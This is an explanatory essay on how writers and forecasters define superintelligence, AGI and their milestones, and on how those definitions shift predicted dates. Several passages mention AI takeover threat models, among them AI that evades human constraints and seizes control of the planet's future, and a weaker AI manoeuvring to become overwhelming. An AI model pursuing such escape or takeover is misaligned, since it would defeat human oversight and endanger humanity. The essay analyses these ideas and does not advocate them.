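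"Superintelligent AI" is superhuman AI that vastly outstrips human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people could compete with it in any practically important domain. "Practically important" usefully excludes games like tic-tac-toe. "Vastly" is undefined, and one commenter on *The Problem* called phrases such as "vastly outstrips" "rhetorically bombastic and unsubtle". Yudkowsky and Soares call their definitions very rough but consider them good enough for the book.

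*If Anyone Builds It* mostly uses the two terms interchangeably. Its central claims are that AI will surpass humans and that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own, and neither depends on exactly how large the gap is. The distinction becomes important in Part II, which describes a takeover by AIs that start out only weakly smarter than humans. The book says this scenario helps show that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

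Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Shlegeris that an AI might not have to be far beyond humanity to defeat it. Raemon allowed for this too. He thought it impossible to safely build either an overwhelming AI or a weaker one that understood its own situation and had the advantage of surprise, because the weaker one might manoeuvre its way to becoming overwhelming. They disagree less about whether weaker AI can be dangerous than about which danger the name should refer to.

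Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid "AGI" and "human-level intelligence" because each could mean several things. Someone who calls AI generally intelligent might mean that it has the abilities that made human civilisation possible, or only that people now argue seriously about whether it is smarter than humans. They point out that computers did not reach a human level at chess on any exact day, but had passed that level by the time a program could crush the world champion.

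Around New Year 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra used Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, to dispute the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She also thought that people should set out clearer milestones.

### Names based on consequences

Other terms define AI by its effect on the world. The best known is "transformative AI", which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not require any particular level of intelligence, so a collection of narrow systems could qualify if they changed society enough.

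Raemon found "transformative AI" useful but not quite the term he needed, since AI could transform society without resembling the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. Shlegeris noted that Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen a broad term, although galaxy-brained superintelligence was a core part of its concern. Defining AI by its effect on society avoids the difficulty of comparing minds, but people may not be able to confirm that an AI is transformative until after the transformation, which slow adoption could delay for years however capable the AI was.

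Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, popularised the phrase "God-like AI" in an essay for the *Financial Times* in April 2023. He used it instead of "AGI" because he felt that a three-letter acronym did not convey how enormous the development would be. He described a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. This definition mixes the system's abilities with its effect on the world, and it does not require the system to outmatch all of humanity. Readers who take "God-like" to mean vastly superhuman may therefore be picturing a stronger system than he described.

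Wood (2023), in *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI*, went further and proposed sidelining both "AGI" and "ASI". David Wood, a writer on future technology, offered three acronyms that rhyme with them:

- PCAI, or potentially catastrophic AI, is powerful enough to play a central role in the rapid deaths of, say, more than 100 million people.
- SEMTAI is AI that transforms science, engineering and medicine.
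- PHUAI, or potentially humanity-usurping AI, could evade human attempts to constrain it and take charge of the planet's future, with little regard for humanity.

Wood treats PHUAI as a special case of PCAI. PCAI also includes AI that criminals could misuse, AI that well-meaning developers release before testing it properly, and AI that disrupts jobs and social media so quickly that politicians make disastrous decisions. In that last case, the AI might not be superhuman at anything important, and most of the danger would come from how people reacted to it.

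Wood uses SEMTAI for the kind of AI he wants, and reserves the term for systems more powerful than AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein structures. He says such an AI could produce, for example, cheap and reliable treatments for cancer and ageing, abundant clean energy, and a way to revive people whose bodies are in cryopreservation. These differ greatly in difficulty, and he does not say how many an AI would have to achieve to qualify as SEMTAI. He would be glad to get the benefits from an AI that was not fully general and had no goals of its own.

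Wood defines AI by its consequences so that people can set aside questions such as whether a system truly understands what it is talking about. They still have to judge its abilities, because PCAI and PHUAI refer to what an AI could do. Before a catastrophe, anyone applying those terms would have to work out whether the AI was capable of causing one. One LessWrong user proposed a stricter test for superintelligence itself, which also requires judging a system's abilities. Under this test, a system is superintelligent only if it could either create a utopia or explain how to build an AI that would.

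Some people want a name for the internal features that Wood would set aside. Another LessWrong user asked for a better term for "strong" AGI, meaning AI that keeps learning, has its own beliefs and goals, and can think about any topic. They distinguished the danger of a tool, such as a bomb that somebody may set off, from that of an agent, such as a tiger that wants to eat people and can work out how to reach them. The candidates included "parahuman AGI", "sapient AI" and "artificial open learning agent", and the user settled on "superhuman entities". These names describe a kind of mind that need not be far beyond humanity, so they would not replace "overwhelming superintelligence".

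The table compares the main proposals by what their definitions depend on.

| Term | Author | Date | Basis of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Open Philanthropy | 2016 | Effect on the world |
| God-like AI | Hogarth | 2023 | Ability and effect |
| PCAI, SEMTAI, PHUAI | Wood | 2023 | Effect, actual or potential |
| Superhuman AI, superintelligent AI | Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It | 2025 | Ability |
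| Overwhelming superintelligence | Raemon | Probably late 2025 | Ability relative to humanity, mixed at first with effect |
| Galaxy-brained superintelligence | Shlegeris | In use before Raemon's post | Unpredictability |
| Hyperintelligence | One | Same discussion as Raemon's post | Unclear |
| Takeover-capable AI | A LessWrong commenter | Same discussion | Potential effect, given the world's defences |
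| Independence gaining AGI | Probably jrincayc | In use before Raemon's post | Potential effect, given the available equipment |

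## Where do forecasters set the thresholds?

A forecaster needs a threshold that others can later judge met or unmet, because a prediction of superintelligence by 2030 cannot be proved wrong if the forecaster never said what would count as superintelligence. Anthropic, for example, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this will probably not happen, but first has to restate the prediction precisely enough to be tested.

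Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 if defined as unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, but 2116 if defined as all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job too, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Respondents probably pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation".

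AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has also asked researchers how likely machines are to become "vastly better" than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty years of human-level AI. The two periods distinguish rapid improvement from gradual improvement. But a researcher who takes "vastly" to mean twice as good is judging a lower threshold than one who takes it to mean a thousand times as good.

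AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has mostly stopped using the term "AGI" in its own work and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones.

### The milestones in AI 2027

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from AI that can do all its coding to superintelligence in nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, define four milestones along the way:

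- A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, on 5 per cent of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for the whole of the best researcher's job, including deciding which experiments to run.
- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is vastly better than the best human at AI research.
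- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 superhuman coders, each able to finish in a day a task that takes its best programmer a month. The first two milestones therefore require large numbers of very fast AIs but no more skill than the best person has, while the third requires greater skill.

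Kokotajlo and Lifland quantify "vastly better" using the differences between people. They start with the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best researcher rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which about 3.25 came from research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

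A SIAR must be twice as far above the best researcher as the best researcher is above the median, measured on a logarithmic scale. Doubling a distance on that scale means squaring the ratio, so if the best researcher has 3.25 times the median researcher's research taste, a SIAR must have roughly ten times (3.25 × 3.25) the best researcher's.

The definitions are still vague in places. The one for SIAR also describes the AI as "2 doublings more" above the top researcher than that person is above the median, which would mean multiplying 3.25 by four, giving 13 rather than ten. The two readings are close here, but if the best researcher were 16 times as good as the median, the "doublings" reading would require an AI 64 times better than the best researcher, and the other would require one 256 times better.

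The definition of ASI is looser. ASI is "much better" than the best human in one table and "vastly better" in another. The full definition first describes ASI as roughly a SAR for every cognitive task, which would require only the skill of the best human in each field, at high speed. It then sets a much higher standard of twice the gap between the median professional and the best one. "Every cognitive task" also includes games like tic-tac-toe, with no exception.

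The calculations use the stricter readings, so the loose wording harms readers' understanding of the dates more than the dates themselves. A bigger weakness is that the dates rest largely on intuitive judgement, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge.

### How the threshold enters the calculation

The *Takeoff Forecast* assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training does not grow. It estimates how long people would need to reach each later milestone without AI help, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

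| Milestone | Median date | 80 per cent interval | Time to the next milestone without AI help | Speed-up of AI software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | None | 4 years, unless the first SC is already a SAR | 5 times |
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 19 years | 25 times |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 95 years | 250 times |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | None | 2,000 times |

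The 19 years between SAR and SIAR follow from the double gap in the definition. Suppose researchers have put in ten years of work, at the 2025 rate, by the time AI matches the median researcher, and need five more to match the best. Crossing that gap multiplies the total by 1.5. Under the model's assumption that each further gap of the same size multiplies the total by 1.5 again, two more gaps take it from 15 years to nearly 34, a difference of about 19 years.

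That figure depends on how many gaps the definition requires. If a SIAR had to be only one gap above the best researcher, the same formula would give 7.5 years, and three gaps would give about 36. If AI sped up progress by a constant factor of 25, these periods would shrink to about 4 months for one gap, 9 for two and 17 for three. But the speed-up would itself be growing, and the simulation's median for two gaps is about four months.

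The choice of threshold therefore makes a large difference only if AI does not greatly accelerate its own development. The median dates for SAR and ASI are nine months apart, but the late ends of their intervals are more than seventy years apart. Someone who expects a slow transition has to say which milestone they mean, while confusing the two in a fast transition would cause an error of only months.

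Most of the distance from SIAR to ASI comes from needing a larger lead over humans, not from needing to cover more tasks. A SIAR's lead is measured against the researchers at one company. Achieving the same lead over the whole field would take a little less than another jump the size of the one from SAR to SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that extending this lead to every other cognitive task would take only about half a jump, because many research skills would transfer. If those skills transfer less than they expect, ASI could come much later even if the earlier milestones arrive on time.

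### The revised milestones

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder (AC) as its main coding milestone. An AC can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff using 5 per cent of the company's computing power, but it does not have to be 30 times as fast as the best coder. Under the test in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to work out which option it would prefer.

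The group kept the term "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) but made the definition easier to meet. A SAR now has to match the productivity of a team as skilled as the company's best researcher. It no longer has to be 30 times faster and more numerous as well, so a SAR date from 2026 is not directly comparable with the one in *AI 2027*.

The model also added a milestone between automated research and ASI, the top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which equals or beats the leading specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The test is whether, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 per cent of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10 per cent of them with half the country's AI computing power. People could begin to check this by giving the system real jobs.

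ASI still requires twice the gap between ordinary and outstanding people, now at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. But the model measures the gap in standard deviations, a unit of how widely a group's members are spread around its average. The procedure has four steps:

1. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real group, as if from parallel Earths.
2. Find the percentile of that imaginary population at which the AI's ability would fall.
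3. Convert the percentile into standard deviations above the median, using the bell curve.
4. Check whether the AI is at least twice as far above the best real person as that person is above the median.

To pass, an AI must be three times as far above the median as the best person. If the best person is one in a thousand, they are about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the AI must be about 9.3 above it. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^19 would reach that level. The definition uses imaginary Earths because only about 10^11 people have ever lived.

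The result also depends on the size of the profession. The best of a hundred people is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the median and the best of a million about 4.8, so the AI would need to reach about 7 in a profession of a hundred and 14 in a profession of a million. To avoid this, AI Futures Project imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained for the job in question. This makes the standard more consistent between professions, though it doesn't settle whether any multiple of the human range is a sound unit of intelligence.

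### Which milestones are moderately superhuman?

The table classifies the milestones by the terms used earlier.

| Milestone | What the AI must match or exceed | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| AC | A company's coding staff | Narrow, and not necessarily superhuman |
| SC | The best coder's skill, with 30 times the speed and many copies | Narrowly superhuman |
| SAR, as revised | A team of researchers as good as the company's best | Narrow, at about the top human level |
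| SIAR | The best AI researcher, by twice the median-to-best gap | Narrowly superhuman, by a large margin |
| TED-AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | On the lower edge of moderately superhuman |
| ASI | The best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap | Beyond moderately superhuman, but not necessarily vastly superhuman |

"Narrow" is relative here, because a system that could do all of an AI researcher's work would need a wide range of skills and would probably be useful in many other jobs.

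ASI is the hardest to place. The AI Futures definition requires a lead of twice the gap, which is more than "somewhat better" than the best person, but it still compares the AI with individuals, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold uses large groups of experts. An AI could meet the AI Futures definition and still lose to a well-organised institution at a task where having more people or equipment helps. It could also meet the definition and be too good for any number of people to match, as the best chess programs seem to be.

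Other writers use the same words for different levels of capability. In November 2026 thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saw a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, meaning an AI that could fully automate AI research (SAR) or do all digital tasks (TED-AI). AI Futures Project puts ASI above both. Around the same time, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She expected the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", which would make them vastly superhuman AI, or close to it. A reader could easily take thezvi's forecast and Cotra's statement for the same prediction.

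### How the label changes the date

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, put his median for full automation of coding in mid-2032. He gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence (ASI) would follow an automated coder within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three. His median gap between the two was therefore between one and three years.

A single run of a model can give a false impression of precision. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), reported the new model's representative dates as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for ASI, just over three years apart, but cautioned that they were typical values from a probabilistic model. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects to reports that compared such output with the date in the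 original scenario. The scenario used the group's most likely year. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year can be well before its median, the year by which the event has an even chance of happening.

The group's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In April Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance of a SAR before 2029, about half a year after his April median for AC. The gap between his AC and SAR medians was probably a little longer than that, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly since the spring.

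Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. All of them now thought that a SAR, which would automate AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI, which would equal top experts at nearly everything, a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. ASI, with its double gap, is a more demanding target than either.

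Their main new evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mother Jones notes that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate that changed these dates most. thezvi thought a SAR in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline.

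### Turning a milestone into a measurement

Even with a clear definition, a forecaster has to choose which measurement to extrapolate. The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecaster then has to estimate what horizon an automated coder would have. In April Kokotajlo kept the same definition of an automated coder but lowered his median estimate of its horizon, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower estimate was one of several reasons why his forecast moved.

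By August the group considered this a serious weakness. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how long the result takes to double. An increase from 1.5 to 2 is one doubling, and an increase from 2 to 3 is another. They also tried extrapolating revenue.

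An AC is a system that makes human coders unnecessary, so uplift is closer to the definition than a test score is. But how much uplift marks the threshold is still uncertain. In its full model, AI Futures Project infers the number from the model's behavior rather than setting it by hand, partly by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that eventually reaches 100%.

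Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate how close these milestones are, because test designers favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is strong evidence against inferring the arrival of an automated coder directly from a benchmark, because replacing a coding staff means doing the messy work too. It does not directly contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, since Naam's data come mainly from OpenAI and Google.

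### What makes the interval long or short

In the AI Futures Model, research taste is the main obstacle between an automated coder and a SAR. Automating the coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but people still choose the experiments, which still need time on the company's chips. The *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that making coding about 100 times faster would speed up research only about fivefold. The interval between the two milestones is short if AI has good research taste by the time it can do all the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a SAR, in which case there would be no interval.

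After that, AI gets better at choosing experiments, which speeds up progress, but good ideas become harder to find, which slows it down. The outcome depends on whether each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes more or less time than the one before. In the median case of the December 2025 model, each doubling would take about 20 per cent longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. Successive doublings got faster in 38 per cent of the simulations.

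The difference quickly becomes very large. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last, ten doublings take about 13 years. If each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, roughly the ratio used in the *AI 2027* model, any number of doublings fits into 20 months. In practice, growing computing power would shorten the time taken in the first case, and the limits of intelligence would eventually stop the doublings in the second.

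Both of the model's main forecasters expected ASI to follow AC somewhat sooner than the model predicted. Lifland raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusted the model's estimate of this interval less than its estimate of when AC would arrive, and did not expect much evidence about the interval to appear within a year.

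### The forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit predictions. Its question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), written by a user called casens, asks how long the first superintelligent AI will take to follow a weak form of AGI. In July 2025 the median of 320 forecasters was 29.9 months. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from about 8 months to 10 years, and the combined forecast gave a 12 per cent chance of more than 50 years. By late October the median had risen to 32.6 months.

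Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) is a similar question, but its end point is the first superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Its forecast stood at 22.4 months when the forecast for casens' question stood at 32.6. The comparison is rough because the two questions had different numbers of forecasters, but it makes sense to expect the more limited system sooner.

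The length of the forecast depends as much on the starting point as on the end. Andy Matuschak, a researcher who designs tools for learning, called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because it did as well as a well-educated teenager on most short intellectual tasks. He thought Metaculus's stricter criteria for weak AGI described something more like a weak ASI. In his terms, the Metaculus questions measure the time from one kind of superintelligence to another. Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the 32.6 months would have ended around the end of 2025.

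## In how many domains must an AI surpass humans?

Most of the forecasters' milestones cover a single line of work each, so an AI could reach several of them and still not be a superintelligence under any definition that requires breadth. Whether it qualifies depends on how many other domains the definition requires, and on how to treat an AI that is far ahead of people in some domains and behind in others.

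### Names for the narrow case

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. The word "greatly" makes the term slightly stricter than "narrowly superhuman AI", which covers a lead of any size. Sotos rejected "narrow superintelligence" because it is wordier and because it corrupts the meaning that Bostrom and Good gave to "superintelligence". Once people speak of narrow and general superintelligence, "superintelligence" alone no longer implies breadth.

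Erler and Müller (2025) report in *AI as IA* that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass humans in certain domains but are useless outside them. Their examples are Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which is a little less narrow because it plays go and shogi as well as chess.

Microsoft's phrase "medical superintelligence" limits the word "superintelligence" to one domain. But medicine includes diagnosing illnesses, choosing treatments, operating and talking to patients, and the phrase alone does not indicate how many of these the AI must do better than doctors.

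A collection of narrow systems might eventually surpass humans in many domains. Erler and Müller discuss proposals for an AI adviser that would outdo any human expert at moral reasoning without being an AGI. They suspect that if such an adviser is possible, superhuman advisers on money, health and careers are too, since those subjects may not demand more complex reasoning. They leave open whether separate advisers could coexist for long or AGI would soon follow.

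"Artificial narrow intelligence" (ANI) sets a lower standard. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, define it as a system that performs a single narrow function at human level or better, so it need not be superhuman at all. They add that most experts still put ChatGPT in this category. ChatGPT plainly has more than one function, but it falls under ANI because the scheme has no category between one function and almost any intellectual task.

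### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a finer scheme that rates performance and generality separately. It defines performance by comparison with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but it does not need a body.

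| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Computing with people doing some of the steps |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
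| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None; the name for this level is ASI |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system must match the median person who is literate and fluent in English, which is harder than matching the median person in the world.

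The examples are placed approximately, and other writers would place some of them differently. Deep Blue is only Exceptional here, but Erler and Müller count it as a domain-specific superintelligence. Sotos classes the calculator as a savant, while Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 Emerging because, although these were already Competent at short essays and simple programs, they were still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

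Morris and colleagues deliberately leave "most" vague. They expect the percentage to be very high but probably below 100, since individual people are generally intelligent despite having gaps. Elsewhere they write that a system is general for practical purposes if it passes the majority of a good benchmark, including new tasks added by the testers. An AI that surpassed humans in 60 per cent of tasks would meet the second description but not the first. The five-level scale of generality in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) would help here, because it separates a system that can operate in the majority of human cognitive domains (level 4) from one that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks (level 5).

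The top performance level has a different gap, because an AI reaches Level 5 by outperforming every human, with no minimum margin. A general AI that was only slightly better than the best person at most tasks would therefore be an ASI, and so would one that all of humanity together could not match. Percentiles cannot separate the two, because they measure the share of people a system outperforms, and both systems outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might also have abilities that people lack entirely, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. They do not require such abilities, so their "ASI" can be a moderately superhuman AI.

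### Jagged profiles

A single level is least informative when a system's abilities are very uneven. Such abilities are usually called "jagged", a word O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote about "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Karpathy probably took it from a 2023 paper on the "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that are easy for AI and tasks that look about as difficult but that AI can't do.

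In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) worked out an example with two tests. These were AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school pupils, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. They converted each score into standard deviations above or below the human average.

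| Test | Human average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 13.20 (+1.99) | 14.25 (+2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (+0.47) |

If human scores follow a bell curve, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in about the top 3 per cent of experts at mathematics and the bottom 16 per cent of people at the puzzles. Its successor was above average at both, so a weakness that looks permanent in AI can disappear within one generation of models.

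Morris and colleagues also propose a jaggedness index, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the tests. With only two tests, the index is half the difference between the two scores, so it fell from 1.50 to 0.91. An index of zero would mean that the model was equally far above, or below, the human average on every test. They offer the figures to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two tests.

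The method works badly for superhuman AI unless the tests are hard enough. A perfect score would put a model 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME but only 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, because the human average on ARC-AGI-1 is closer to the maximum. A model that never made a mistake would therefore still look jagged, with an index of about 0.47.

In the 2026 paper, an AI's level of AGI is a floor, and its strengths are spikes above that floor. These terms can describe a system that the usual labels miss, one with a floor at about the human level and vastly superhuman spikes in, say, programming and mathematics. Such a system is too broad to be narrowly superhuman, but it isn't moderately superhuman either, because in most domains some people are still better.

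Because AI abilities are uneven, definitions of AGI that once seemed interchangeable could be met at very different times. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a preschool child to that of a PhD graduate, it might have met all of them at about the same time. Serious people declared AGI achieved on three occasions between April 2025 and February 2026, while others still expect it to take a decade or more.

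### Scoring ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human ability tests. The paper summarises an AI's uneven abilities in a single score. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

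| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

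The 57 per cent figure is for a model from 2025. In August 2026 the framework's website still listed only these two models, so the table doesn't show how newer ones would perform.

Each domain has a maximum score, so an AI cannot use superhuman ability in one to make up for a failure in another. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, and its score would not rise if it became the best mathematician in the world. The cap suits a definition of human-level AI, but it means the score cannot identify a superintelligence, because a moderately superhuman AI and a vastly superhuman one would both get 100 per cent.

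The choice of ten domains also affects the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate domains. If they had averaged the two into one and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61 per cent instead of 57, because its zero for storage would count for about half as much. GPT-4 would rise by less than one point.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, presents another list of ten dimensions, also based on research on human cognition. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 450* that two of them are composites. If a composite draws on the other eight, a simple average of all ten would count some abilities twice.

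Lists of practical skills are much longer. Morris and colleagues mention an American database of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills. If "virtually all" means 95 per cent, an AI could fall short in 11 of the American activities or about 700 of the European skills, but in none of the ten cognitive domains, because missing one would leave it at 90 per cent.

### Mean, minimum and dominance

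Suppose there are only five domains, and that a point represents the same size of lead in each (it is doubtful whether such a unit exists). System A scores +5 in three domains and −1 in the other two, measured against the best human in each. System B scores +1 in all five. Which is the superintelligence?

| Rule | A | B | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lead | 2.6 | 1 | A |
| Minimum lead | −1 | 1 | B |
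| Share of domains ahead of the best human | 60% | 100% | B |
| Dominance (ahead of the other system in every domain) | Ahead in three | Ahead in two | Neither |

If a definition requires an AI to surpass humans in "every" domain, one failure disqualifies a system, so B qualifies but A does not. "Virtually all" requires only a certain share of domains, but A's 60 per cent is too low on any ordinary reading. Sotos's diagram of a superintelligence shows it beating humans in 17 of 20 domains, or 85 per cent, so he presumably considers that enough.

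Neither phrase implies an average across domains, so calling A a superintelligence because of its large overall lead applies a rule that the best-known definitions do not contain. But those definitions also require a large lead. Bostrom's specifies an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans in virtually all domains. If that means a lead of at least three points, A reaches that lead in three domains and B in none, so neither system meets his definition, although B would be an ASI under *Levels of AGI*.

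The mean and the share both depend on how finely someone divides the domains, even when the AI's abilities stay the same. If they split A's two weak domains into seven, each with the same score of −1, A's mean falls to 0.8 and B overtakes it. If they split the three strong domains into 38, A's mean rises to 4.7 and it surpasses humans in 95 per cent of domains, so it might pass as superhuman in "virtually all" of them.

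Splitting a domain into parts can lower an AI's minimum score but never raise it. The minimum stays the same if the AI scores equally on every part, but this is rare. Stockfish is superhuman at chess as a whole, but it fails if judging blocked positions counts as a separate domain. A long enough list of domains will include something that a person still does better, so a strict minimum rule needs either a short list or some tolerance for failures that don't matter.

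*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies a minimum rule at two stages. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and requires an agent's worst result in every family to pass a threshold. Dominance is a looser way to compare two systems, but it needs no common unit because it compares them separately in each domain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses dominance in an economic model, where an AI is "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. B is supercompetent and A is not, but dominance cannot rank A and B against each other.

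The best rule depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Coey points out in *On Jaggedness* that it often cannot when every step of a job must succeed. Suppose one AI always succeeds at four of a job's five steps and succeeds half the time at the fifth, while another succeeds 90 per cent of the time at each. Both average 90 per cent, but the first completes the job 50 per cent of the time and the second 59 per cent. Coey also expects people to rearrange work into sequences of only the steps AI does well, and the weak domain would then not matter for that work.

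People compensate for their weaknesses in ways that current AI sometimes does not. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, repeatedly failing to produce valid chess endgame positions. It could have checked them by writing a few lines of code with a chess library it had already loaded, but it did not change its approach. A mean of its abilities would include its superhuman programming, even though it did not use that ability to solve this problem.

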